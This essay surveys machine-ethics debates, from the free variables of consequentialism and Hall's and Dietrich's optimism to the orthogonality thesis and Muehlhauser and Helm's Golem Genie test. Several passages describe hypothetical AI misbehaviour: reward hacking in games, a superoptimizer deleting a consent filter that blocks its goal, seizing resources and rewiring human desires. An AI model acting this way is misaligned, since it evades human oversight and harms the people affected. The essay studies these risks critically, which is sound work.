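Consequentialism is the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*). The best-known version, utilitarianism, judges consequences by the welfare of everyone they affect. In their Tokyo paper, *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) noted that some machine ethicists had suggested building artificial moral agents around such theories. These would be full ethical agents, at the top of Moor's scale. Shulman and colleagues cited a 2008 article in which Wallach, Allen and Smit acknowledged that the theories vary a great deal and that this was a serious challenge. *Which consequentialism?* develops that challenge.

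Shulman and colleagues used the term "free variables" for the points that the general theory of consequentialism leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. A programmer has to specify every one of them, whereas a philosopher can leave them open indefinitely.

One of them is what counts as welfare. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a wiki article that summarizes the paper, explains that hedonistic utilitarians count pleasure and pain but disagree over how much each state is worth. Preference utilitarians instead count the satisfaction of preferences, but disagree about what a preference is and whether it must actually be satisfied or only felt to be. For example, a father who dies wrongly believing that his daughter is safe feels that his preference is satisfied even though it isn't.

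A utilitarian machine also has to compare different people's welfare. If a policy relieves one person's headache but spoils another's evening, the machine needs a common scale for both, and no instrument provides one. Finally, it has to combine everyone's welfare into a single number, for instance by adding or averaging.

The Andersons had settled all of these questions in their program Jeremy by counting only pleasure, scoring everyone on one scale and adding up the results. Another utilitarian could have objected to any of these choices.

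In *Ethical machines*, Good (1986) had already raised some of the problems. He suggested that an ultra-intelligent machine might resolve the ambiguities of moral philosophy by maximizing expected utility. But he recognized that its builders would have to estimate how one person's utility compares with another's and decide how much weight future generations deserve.

### Ten people or a thousand

The choice between adding and averaging sounds like a technicality. Its importance depends on what the machine is able to change. Consider two possible populations:

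| | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small population | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Large population | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

The large population is ten times better by total welfare, but the small one is ten times better by average welfare. Two machines, each using a different one of these measures, could therefore make opposite choices given the same facts.

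A weak machine will almost never face this conflict. The total is the average multiplied by the number of people, so both measures rank the options in the same order as long as that number stays the same. Suppose a hospital program has 10 patients, and one schedule gives them a total welfare of 60 while another gives them 50. The averages are 6 and 5, so the first schedule is better by both measures, and the programmer could use either formula without changing the result.

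A machine that can decide how many people exist is in a different situation, and it would not have to stop at the two populations in the table. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources to divide equally among *n* people, and each person's welfare is the square root of his or her share. This fits the table, because 100 units each gives a welfare of 10 and 1 unit each gives a welfare of 1. In general:

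- average welfare = √(1,000 / *n*)
- total welfare = *n* × √(1,000 / *n*) = √(1,000 × *n*)

The average falls as the population grows, while the total rises. A machine that maximizes the average would choose a single person with a welfare of about 32, while one that maximizes the total would keep adding people. A million people would each have a welfare of only about 0.03, but their total would be about 31,600. In reality people need some minimum to have a life worth living, so the second machine would stop somewhere, but it would still create a very different world from the first.

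Most people dislike both outcomes. The philosopher Derek Parfit called one of them the "repugnant conclusion", that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no way of ranking populations can meet all of a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. Any formula a programmer chooses, however clever, will therefore violate at least one of those conditions.

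### Why people who disagree in theory act alike

Utilitarians who disagree about whether to maximize total or average utility do not seem to live very differently. One could infer that machines with different consequentialist theories would also behave much alike, so the free variables would hardly matter.

Shulman and colleagues rejected this inference, according to LessWrong. They drew on research in neuroscience and moral psychology which suggests that moral decisions come from unconscious intuitions, and that the reasons people give are mostly rationalizations. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a well-known case for this view in 2001. If it is right, two utilitarians act alike because they share human intuitions, regardless of their theories. A machine with only the explicit theory would lack these intuitions, including those its designers relied on but never thought to write down.

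For example, if 10 people have a welfare of 10 and another 10 have a welfare of 4, the average is 7, and it would rise to 10 if the second group disappeared. A human who believes in maximizing average welfare would not consider killing the second group, and if someone pointed out the arithmetic, would look for a reason why the theory doesn't really require it. A machine with only the formula would have no reason to look for such an objection.

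The psychological claim is stronger than the argument needs. Some people do change their lives because of a moral argument, as when a utilitarian gives up meat, so stated principles must have some influence. But people often depart from their principles. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, discuss several ways human psychology and behavior deviate from what utilitarianism prescribes. The argument only requires that intuitions stop people from following a theory to its strangest conclusions.

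A simpler explanation for why human consequentialists act alike is that they have little power. Hardly anyone gets to choose between a population of 10 and one of 1,000, so totals and averages rarely conflict in practice. If shared intuitions explain the similarity, a machine might behave strangely as soon as it reaches human level, but if shared limits explain it, the trouble will start only when a machine becomes powerful enough to escape them. Shared intuitions and shared limits probably both play a part, and neither would protect people from a superintelligence.

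### Doubts about programming and learning

Shulman and colleagues were unhappy with both main strategies for building a moral machine. According to LessWrong, they rejected the top-down approach largely because philosophers are unlikely to reach a consensus through debate alone. A designer could pick a theory without a consensus. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, for instance, identifies the fulfillment of preferences as the most plausible definition of moral good. Even with that definition, the machine still needs a way to compare and combine people's preferences.

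They also urged caution about bottom-up approaches, because a machine could generalize wrongly from its examples and so learn the wrong values. The population example shows how this might happen. Suppose a machine learns from a million hospital decisions, none of which affects how many people exist. Adding and averaging fit all these decisions equally well, so no number of such examples can show which rule the teachers had in mind, or whether they would have accepted either. The machine would pass any test made up of similar cases, and its teachers would discover which rule it had learned only when it first had the power to change the size of a population.

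Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology if it is "to fully succeed". According to LessWrong, they also looked to neuroscience and experimental philosophy, which tests people's philosophical intuitions with surveys and experiments. They hoped these fields would help people develop better ethical theories. Machine ethicists had no reason to find this strange, since Wallach and Allen already wanted machines with something like emotions and social skills, and Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* included moral psychology among the subjects the field touches on.

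But psychologists can only find out which intuitions people have, not which ones a machine should follow. For example, many people care more about a stranger nearby than about one far away, and no experiment can settle whether this is a moral insight or a bias.

Tarleton, one of the three authors, soon turned to a different answer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) defended Yudkowsky's proposal of the same name as a way to avoid programming in any particular moral theory. Asking what people would want on reflection gives a reason to keep some intuitions and drop others, since people might give up a bias after thinking about it.

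However, the proposal also has free variables. Baum (2020) argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to find. The designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. A utilitarian programmer faces similar questions about welfare.

### Who cited the papers

People close to MIRI read the two papers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a MIRI chapter that builds on them, cites one for the problems of consequentialist goal systems and the other for the claim that goal systems must be explicit to be safe. This claim need not conflict with the doubts about top-down methods, because a goal can be explicit without being a moral theory. A designer could specify exactly how a machine should work out what people would want, and leave the moral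 conclusions to that procedure. The wiki summary, *Moral Divergence*, also came from this circle. The Alignment Forum's copy, last updated in August 2013, lists among its editors Kaj Sotala, who had published several papers through MIRI.

It is unclear whether any established machine ethicist answered either paper. Allen and Wallach's two paragraphs on Friendly AI in 2012 covered forecasts and stable goals but not the free variables, even though the Tokyo paper had started from a difficulty they had raised. The venue may be part of the reason, since six pages in the proceedings of a regional conference are easy to miss.

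Later researchers ran into the same difficulty. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, lists defining utility as a central problem for anyone building a consequentialist machine. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) presents a scheme in which the designer must state explicitly who deserves moral consideration and which actions or consequences are good or bad. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a written constitution for a consequentialist agent, which defines right action by its outcomes but leaves someone else to specify what is valuable and whose interests count.

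## The 2011 anthology Machine Ethics and the claim that smarter machines will be more moral

Shulman and colleagues feared that a powerful machine would follow a flawed moral theory to its strangest conclusions. Two contributors to the 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics* were much more hopeful. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, expected machines to become more moral than people as they became more intelligent. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that people have a duty to build such machines and then die out. If Hall was right, a superintelligence would need less careful design than the Friendly AI advocates believed, because its morality would come largely from its own intelligence.

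### What the anthology covers

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Machine Ethics*, collected 31 chapters for Cambridge University Press. Many of the authors were established names in the field. Moor contributed a chapter on the nature of machine ethics, Allen, Wallach and Smit their essay "Why Machine Ethics?", and Pereira and Saptawijaya a chapter on modeling morality with logic. Going by the titles and the editors' summaries, very little of the book is about machines beyond human level:

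| Part of the book | Chapters | Chapters on machines beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the field | 3 | One in part (Hall) |
| Importance | 2 | None |
| Objections and open issues | 8 | None |
| Approaches and working systems | 14 | None |
| Visions of the future | 4 | Two (Hall and Dietrich) |

The last part of the book has two chapters, Hall's "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines" and Dietrich's eight-page "Homo Sapiens 2.0". Together with Hall's other chapter, they make up only about a tenth of the book. None of the chapters is by Yudkowsky, Shulman or Hibbard.

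One reason may be that the Andersons drew mostly on older work. *Hall ethics for self improving machines 2011*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that most of the chapters seemed to have appeared before, but that Hall's chapter on self-improvement was new.

### What the editors thought about superhuman machines

In the general introduction to *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson discuss simple machines, not superhuman ones. Their examples are a robot vacuum cleaner, a cash machine and a small robot that gives an elderly woman reminders. In a demonstration video, the robot asks to see her empty pillbox and lectures her about taking her medicine. When she has guests and sends it away, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons thought the robot's behavior showed little respect for her autonomy and encouraged her to expect affection that a machine cannot give. They concluded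 that concern about the ethics of even such simple machines was overdue.

In her chapter on "machine metaethics", Susan Leigh Anderson wrote that a programmer does not need a complete moral theory, because machines work in "specific, limited domains". She advised against letting machines act autonomously where people disagree about what is right, and recommended building programs that advise people before building ones that act on their own.

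Anderson's advice works as long as people decide where a machine operates. It is much harder to apply to an AGI, which would face many questions on which ethicists disagree. Anyone who followed the advice strictly would not let an AGI act autonomously at all.

She did think machines could behave better than people in one respect, because a program can apply the same principles every time, while people often act inconsistently when their emotions carry them away. Her view differs from Hall's similar optimism because this improvement comes from principles that designers choose, which a more intelligent machine would not acquire automatically.

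The Andersons discussed superintelligence directly ten years later, in an interview with two Greek philosophers. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson explained that he and Susan had deliberately kept to immediate, practical concerns because other researchers regarded machine ethics as science fiction. He said it remained to be seen whether superintelligence would become fact. He added that if it did, and people had given little thought to how such machines should treat them, "we will have little say in how they actually do". Friendly AI advocates gave a similar reason for starting early. The Andersons' silence on the subject in 2011 was therefore partly strategic, and does not show that they thought a superintelligence would be harmless.

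### Why Hall expected machines to be more moral

Hall's ideas came from the futurist side of the debate. The anthology's third chapter takes its title from Hall's (2000) essay *Ethics for Machines*. According to the Foresight Institute's post on the *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, he had discussed a draft at a gathering named "Confronting Singularity", and Eric Drexler, the institute's chairman, strongly recommended the final version. In the Andersons' summary of the chapter, Hall compares learning morality to learning a native language. Because humans evolved as social animals, their brains predispose them to pick up moral rules and put them above self-interest. Machines would need people to teach them their responsibilities.

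In a December 2006 lecture, also titled "Ethics for Machines", Storrs-Hall made the bolder prediction that in 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures" and that people would learn their morals from them.

Hall gives his reasons in "The Age of Virtuous Machines", chapter 20 of *Beyond AI*, which the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with risks from technology, republished online. He starts by rejecting the idea that a single AI could become all-powerful overnight. He expected about ten years to pass between the first general AIs able to improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than people. By then, he thought, there would be many AIs with different goals, and no one group would control them. Hall therefore asked how to make them into a stable community of moral agents.

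Hall thought evolution had already solved this problem. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had held computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. A program named tit-for-tat, which cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move, did well by cooperating with other "nice" programs. Hall argued that human morality evolved in a similar way, and that AIs able to recognize each other could form cooperating groups more reliably than people do.

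He also listed ways in which AIs could be better than humans:

- Babies are selfish because evolution had to prepare them for the harshest surroundings. An AI could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to.
- AIs could do without sexual jealousy and the human respect for rank. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, ordinary people were willing to hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to.
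- Anger and the thirst for revenge deter wrongdoers where there is no law, but police do this better.
- AIs could copy memories from one another, so each could draw on the moral lessons of many lifetimes.
- An AI with no fixed lifespan has a long future to lose, and it cannot expect to die before someone discovers its crimes.
- AIs could read all of moral philosophy, economics and game theory and understand it better than people do. They could also understand their own motives better, and so deceive themselves less.

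This list rests on a general view of moral progress. Hall wrote that human genes have hardly changed in 40,000 years, but people have gone from constant war between small tribes to living in peace across whole continents. He attributed this mostly to better ideas and said that ethics and science are, to a surprising degree, the same thing. He cited a negative correlation between crime and IQ, as well as World Bank figures that put average wealth per person at $439,063 in rich countries and $7,532 in poor ones. Most of the wealth in rich countries came from education and institutions such as the rule of law. Hall took this as evidence that honesty benefits people in the long run and that intelligent people are more likely to realize it.

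### Which traits would survive self-improvement

A self-improving AI can rewrite itself, so good traits are of little use if it later removes them. Hall borrowed the mathematical idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. He advised designers to look for desirable traits that an AI would have no reason to drop, and to start with those. He suggested five:

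- intelligence
- knowledge of economics and game theory
- the ability to give others a guarantee of trustworthiness, for instance by letting them inspect its program
- the absence of violent emotions
- self-interest, which lets a community reward good behavior and punish bad behavior

This is a useful way to think about the problem, and it resembles Yudkowsky's search for stable goals. Hall's reasons for expecting the traits to last are also plausible. An AI that understands economics is unlikely to consider forgetting it an improvement.

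But none of the five traits is concern for people. A con artist can be intelligent, know a lot about economics, stay calm and look after his own interests. He lacks only the ability to guarantee that he will keep his word, and he might be glad to have it, because it would let him make deals with people who would otherwise refuse. An AI could likewise give guarantees to partners it needed and none to anyone else. Its self-interest helps a community only while the community is strong enough to punish it.

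Hall saw part of this difficulty. Under the heading "The Bad News", he wrote that AIs could differ in ability far more than people do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources might remove the pressure to cooperate. He expected companies to build selfish AIs, and armies to build AIs with different but equally disturbing motives. He concluded that AIs have "a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are", but that many would be selfish.

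### Dietrich's case for replacing humanity

Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, agreed that machines could be morally better than people but drew a much more radical conclusion. In his 2007 essay *After the Humans are Gone*, he responded to a History Channel program that listed AI among seven possible causes of human extinction. He saw no reason for alarm, and thought the best outcome for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

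The anthology chapter, Dietrich (2011), *Homo Sapiens 2.0*, gives the argument in a form that is easy to set out in steps:

1. People become more moral over time, but their nature sets a limit.
2. The limit is too low for all life on Earth to flourish.
3. People can build machines that surpass them in various abilities, and AI is making progress.
4. People should therefore build their own replacements and "exit stage left".

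Dietrich added that humanity will probably die out anyway, as 99 percent of species have over the last 3.5 billion years. He thought a moral successor was unlikely to evolve naturally, so it was up to people to build one.

His argument depends less than Hall's on intelligence having good effects, because he wanted people to engineer their replacements, and they could deliberately try to give those machines good motives. Anyone who thinks an intelligent machine can be bad can still accept this part of the argument.

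The step from better machines to human extinction is much weaker. If people cannot become moral enough on their own, moral machines might help them, as Hall hoped. Some philosophers have proposed using biomedical methods to improve human moral psychology. Dietrich would have to show that neither could work and that a world without people is worth the loss of everyone's future. Someone who values human lives for their own sake has no reason to accept that loss just because the machines would behave better.

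People with limited morals may also fail to recognize a better morality when they have built it. Even "the flourishing of all life" leaves a designer to decide how to compare the welfare of humans, animals and machines, which raises the same difficulties as the free variables of consequentialism. People can correct a mistake in these judgments only while they are still alive and in control. The standard scenarios of AI risk also involve a very poor successor, such as a machine without consciousness that pursues one badly chosen goal forever.

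### The reply about crime and IQ

In the best-known reply to Hall, Muehlhauser and Helm quoted his claim about crime as an example of anthropomorphic bias, the habit of assuming that other things are like people. They argued that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain why crime and IQ correlate.

Intelligent people may commit fewer crimes for economic reasons. Hall himself wrote that almost all career criminals are poor. A person who does well on intelligence tests can usually earn a good living legally, and so has less to gain from theft and more to lose in prison. An AI has no such career to protect. People with high and low IQs also have much the same kind of brain, including a capacity for sympathy, so statistics comparing them cannot show how an intelligent being without any sympathy would behave.

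Muehlhauser and Helm also explained why the inference is tempting. People associate intelligence with good qualities, perhaps because their positive feelings about it shape their other judgments of it. AI researchers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. A machine with the goal of making paperclips could be extremely intelligent in this sense and have no tendency to be honest or modest.

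Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had already argued in a 2010 paper that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Muehlhauser and Helm listed the paper among the works that warn of disaster if an AI's goals differ from ours. A superintelligence might still be benevolent, but people need a reason other than its intelligence to expect this, such as knowing how the designers chose its goals.

These replies do not dispose of Hall's whole case, because the crime statistic was only one of his arguments. The others support three different claims, which he did not clearly separate:

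| Claim | Hall's support for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A smarter machine knows more about morality | It can read and understand all of moral philosophy, economics and history | It may learn only what people believe about morality |
| It acts on what it knows | People became better as they became smarter | Knowing what is right may not create a motive to do it |
| Cooperation pays it | Trade, a long lifespan and groups of honest machines | It may gain more by using force |

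Several of Hall's other points, such as the absence of jealousy, support none of these claims, because they concern traits that designers could leave out of any machine, even a stupid one.

### Whether cooperation pays

Hall bases his main argument that AIs would cooperate with people on the economic law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. After an eight-hour day, you have 64 widgets and he has eight doohickeys. You trade him 12 widgets for all his doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making those alone would have taken you eight and a half hours. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours.

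The arithmetic is right, but it compares trade only with having no dealings. Suppose you are an AI that can take over Joe's workshop and run a copy of yourself there. The copy makes 32 doohickeys a day, and you keep all 64 widgets. Unless the takeover takes a lot of resources or somebody can prevent it, you do much better by robbing Joe than by trading with him.

Hall's bad news was nearly the same point. If two agents with different goals can both use a resource, he wrote, each does better by using it for its own purposes. The case for cooperation is therefore good for AIs of roughly equal strength and for an AI that still needs people, but weak for a superintelligence that could do everything people do with the same land and energy. A group of AIs might even cooperate honestly with each other at people's expense.

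### Knowing what is right and doing it

Hall's claim about moral knowledge is the most plausible of the three. Philosophers disagree about what moral knowledge is, but a superintelligence could at least predict people's moral judgments and find inconsistencies in their arguments. It is harder to say whether these abilities would affect what it does.

The standard reason to doubt that smarter machines will be more moral is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom published in 2012. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the journal *Analysis*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defended the thesis against two objections.

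One objection is that moral reasoning and general intelligence are connected. The philosopher Peter Railton pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on the same abilities as learning about the rest of the world. Dung replied that the thesis allows for this. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips.

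People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, so one might expect a superintelligence to do the same. Dung answered that the truly basic human goals may be drives such as breathing and eating, which people do not revise. He also suggested that humans and AIs may differ, because training can fix an AI's goals separately from its ability to reason.

The other objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are. Olle Häggström had pointed out that three views together seem to guarantee a moral superintelligence:

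- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- These truths can become known, so a superintelligence would know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that an action is right has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).

Each view is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent toward internalism. But as few as 7 percent may have held both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

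Dung's main reply is that internalists hold that a judgment without any motivation is not a genuine moral judgment. They do not predict that learning moral facts will change someone's behavior. If a superintelligence stated that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting", Dung wrote, and he is right, since the victims would be dead either way.

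Dung found some further support in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize reward under a rule that its designers choose. Some systems have become superhuman at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal. Dung left open whether any reward rule could be used to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If not, general intelligence would put some limits on an AI's goals.

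The philosopher Steve Petersen made a better case for optimism than Hall's by starting from this question of how an AI gets its goals. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argued that programmers cannot write out any complex goal in full. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn its final goal, and Petersen thought it would do so by making its goals and beliefs fit together. Such an AI would be reasoning about what to aim for, so ethical reasoning could shape its goals.

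Petersen illustrated coherence with the example of a woman who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anesthetic, but she knows she will cancel when the day arrives, so she has to work against her future self. He concluded that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves and treated this as a first step toward ethics.

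His argument avoids the gap between knowledge and motivation because the reasoning shapes the goal. But Petersen acknowledged the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent tyrant could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. Because coherence alone is a weak standard, Petersen needed additional beliefs to lead the machine to ethics. He claimed only that an ethical superintelligence was more probable than Bostrom had allowed.

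### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people share Hall's expectation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with about 3,900 participants. In several of them, participants read about either a man named Tom or a system called OmegaAI, then rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous he or it was. Participants generally rated the more intelligent version as more moral.

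This could have been a reasonable inference about moral knowledge. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and about moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are.

In one of these studies, 362 people rated either Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased that agent's intelligence. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI also rose, but trust in Tom did not. Participants were therefore more willing to infer good motives from intelligence when judging the machine, although Muehlhauser and Helm thought there was least reason to do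 so in that case.

Across the studies, greater intelligence sometimes made an AI seem more dangerous to participants, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference, so they were not simply complacent. They were judging short descriptions of an imaginary system, and might react differently to one they had used.

The expectation that smarter machines will be more moral has some basis in experience, because more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to safety training, in which developers reward acceptable behavior and test for failures. A capable model without this training, or one retrained to remove its effects, does not show the same agreement.

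## Muehlhauser and Helm's test of moral theories against a superintelligent machine, 2012

Muehlhauser and Helm's reply to Hall was the first part of a longer argument. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, and Louie Helm worked there. They argued that philosophers had not yet found a moral theory that anyone should want a superintelligence to carry out, and they recommended a different kind of goal. Their chapter is the fullest case the institute made to machine ethicists.

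Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter came out in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection from the academic publisher Springer. Eden, Moor and colleagues, who edited the book, included both proponents and skeptics of the singularity and printed short commentaries after most of the chapters. James Moor, the second editor, had described four kinds of ethical agent, which gave machine ethics much of its vocabulary. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted his advice that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics".

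Muehlhauser and Helm had summarized the argument on the book's blog in November 2011, in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics (Abstract)*. Muehlhauser asked readers of the forum LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, and replaced the draft with a preprint at the end of March 2012. Springer kept the original title, but the institute's own copy, which has minor changes, is titled "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". This title fits better because people used "singularity" for several ideas, and the argument depends only on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

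### Why they wrote "superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm avoided the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with qualities that a machine need not have. These associations vary between cultures. Chinese people tend to associate intelligence with modesty and perseverance, while studies in Africa found more emphasis on social skills.

Muehlhauser and Helm used the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligent machine". They meant a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. Such a machine need not be conscious or open to moral argument.

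The new word, "optimizer," removes one bias but assumes that the machine is trying to maximize something, which an intelligent being may not be doing. Muehlhauser and Helm explained in a footnote that they meant a future AI with a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. They set aside the reinforcement learning systems of their time, whose only goal is reward and which might seize control of their own reward signal. They also left out machines modeled on the human brain and the possibility that several superintelligences would compete.

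### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm introduced their test with a story. A genie that nobody can stop visits you and promises to return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time, and you cannot change your mind later. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

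They named it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its owner says. One golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has two properties that make it dangerous:

- **Superpower.** It can reshape the world, so it will reach its goals by very efficient methods that people do not expect.
- **Literalness.** It "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", and so does things that seem to people to violate common sense.

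The danger comes from combining literalness with great power. A literal machine with little power might ruin a dish, which its owner can replace. A powerful machine that understood and cared about its owner's purpose would stop polishing in time. Muehlhauser and Helm thought a superoptimizer would probably be both literal and powerful, because common sense is a set of psychological adaptations that evolved in humans, and an artificial mind might lack them.

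The story also shows why it matters that philosophers have found a counterexample to nearly every moral theory. Someone who believes that people must always keep their promises, for instance, may have to leave a car crash victim to die in order to be on time for lunch. A person would ignore the theory and help the victim, but the genie would follow it.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's draft thought the genie seemed forced, and another pointed out that it hardly appears after the tests begin. The same is true of the published chapter, where the tests all concern the superoptimizer.

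### Pleasure, suffering and desire

The test itself is simple. Take a moral theory, make it the goal of a machine with superpower and literalness, and ask whether people would want the result. Muehlhauser and Helm began with versions of utilitarianism:

| Goal | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximize human pleasure, as neuroscientists now understand it | Use drugs or surgery to make every sensation as pleasurable as possible, or to make people feel bliss while lying still on the ground |
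| Maximize reward signals in any kind of mind | Fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it can |
| Minimize human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Maximize the satisfaction of human desires | Rewire people's brains so that they want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground |

The first row relies on the finding that certain small regions of the brain add what neuroscientists call a "pleasure gloss" to sensations, such as a sweet taste. Pleasure does not seem to be a sensation of its own. A machine that could control those regions would not need to provide anything that people normally enjoy.

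The last row needs explaining, because satisfying people's desires sounds much safer than maximizing pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm gave two reasons why the machine might change the desires instead. One is that people's preferences are often inconsistent. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Whatever the machine serves her, she would rather have something else. The other is that people's desires conflict. If two runners both want to win the same race, the machine can satisfy at most one of them, but it can satisfy both by making them want only to lie down.

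Muehlhauser and Helm counted a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants really happens, so the machine cannot succeed by deceiving people. Rewiring people's desires still meets this requirement, because the new desires really are satisfied.

A programmer could try to prevent this by counting only the desires that people have now. Nearly everyone wants not to be rewired, so the machine would do badly by its own standard if it rewired them. This would be an improvement, and Muehlhauser and Helm did not discuss it at this point. But different people's desires would still conflict, and the machine would forever serve the desires people had at one moment, including those they would later have regretted.

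### Rules and learned cases

Some machine ethicists wanted machines to follow rules. Muehlhauser and Helm repeated the familiar difficulties, such as rules that conflict or do not cover every situation. They then asked where in the machine the rules would be.

If the rules are outside the machine's goals, they are obstacles to achieving those goals. A hospital program, for example, might have the goal of reducing deaths and a separate filter that blocks any operation without the patient's consent. A superoptimizer could delete the filter or write a second program without one. To stop it, the designers would have to think of every way around the filter before the machine did.

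If the rules are part of the machine's goals, it no longer has a motive to remove them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his chapter for Eden and colleagues, where he wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. But the rules are still difficult to define. "Do not harm humans" requires definitions of "harm" and "humans", and if the programmers define harm as pain in the nervous system, the machine can again meet its goal by interfering with people's brains.

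Muehlhauser and Helm then turned to machines that learn moral principles from particular cases. Good had suggested such a machine in the 1980s. It would study many examples of behavior that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and form general theories from them. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this was unsafe for two reasons:

- The machine may learn the wrong principle because of a coincidence in the examples. If the cases that its designers use to check it share the coincidence, they will not notice.
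- A superintelligence will create situations unlike anything in its training, so even a principle that fits every example may fail.

Muehlhauser and Helm concluded, citing one of the 2009 Tokyo papers, that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. This doesn't follow from the two dangers alone. The dangers show that learned goals can go wrong, but the earlier tests had shown the same for explicit goals. The advantage of an explicit goal is that people can read it and look for mistakes, which helps only if they can recognize them.

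### The story about the tanks

Muehlhauser and Helm gave only one example of a misleading coincidence, a famous story in which the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs it had not seen before but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

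Muehlhauser and Helm took the tank story from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk (2015) found that the article introduces the story as a "legend" and gives no source. The chapter's quotation is worded somewhat differently and omits that warning. Yudkowsky told the same story elsewhere in the book, with the weather reversed, but added that it might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report.

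Gwern's later investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, cast further doubt on the story. Gwern collected many versions and found that they contradict each other. In some, the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it picks up the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. Gwern traced the probable origin to a 1960s conference, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker whether a network might merely have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin was only raising a possibility, and the researchers had chosen their pictures in a way that avoided the problem.

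The story isn't needed to show that networks sometimes learn accidental features of their training data. Gwern accepts that this is a real problem, though a smaller one than the legend suggests. But an invented case, unlike a real one, cannot show how often this happens or how hard it is to detect.

### Theories that the test leaves out

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every existing theory would have bad results. They listed more than a dozen that they had no space to test, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories, Kant's ethics and Ross's prima facie duties, and invited readers to run the test themselves. Their examples therefore support the narrower conclusion that several popular theories would be disastrous goals for a literal and very powerful machine.

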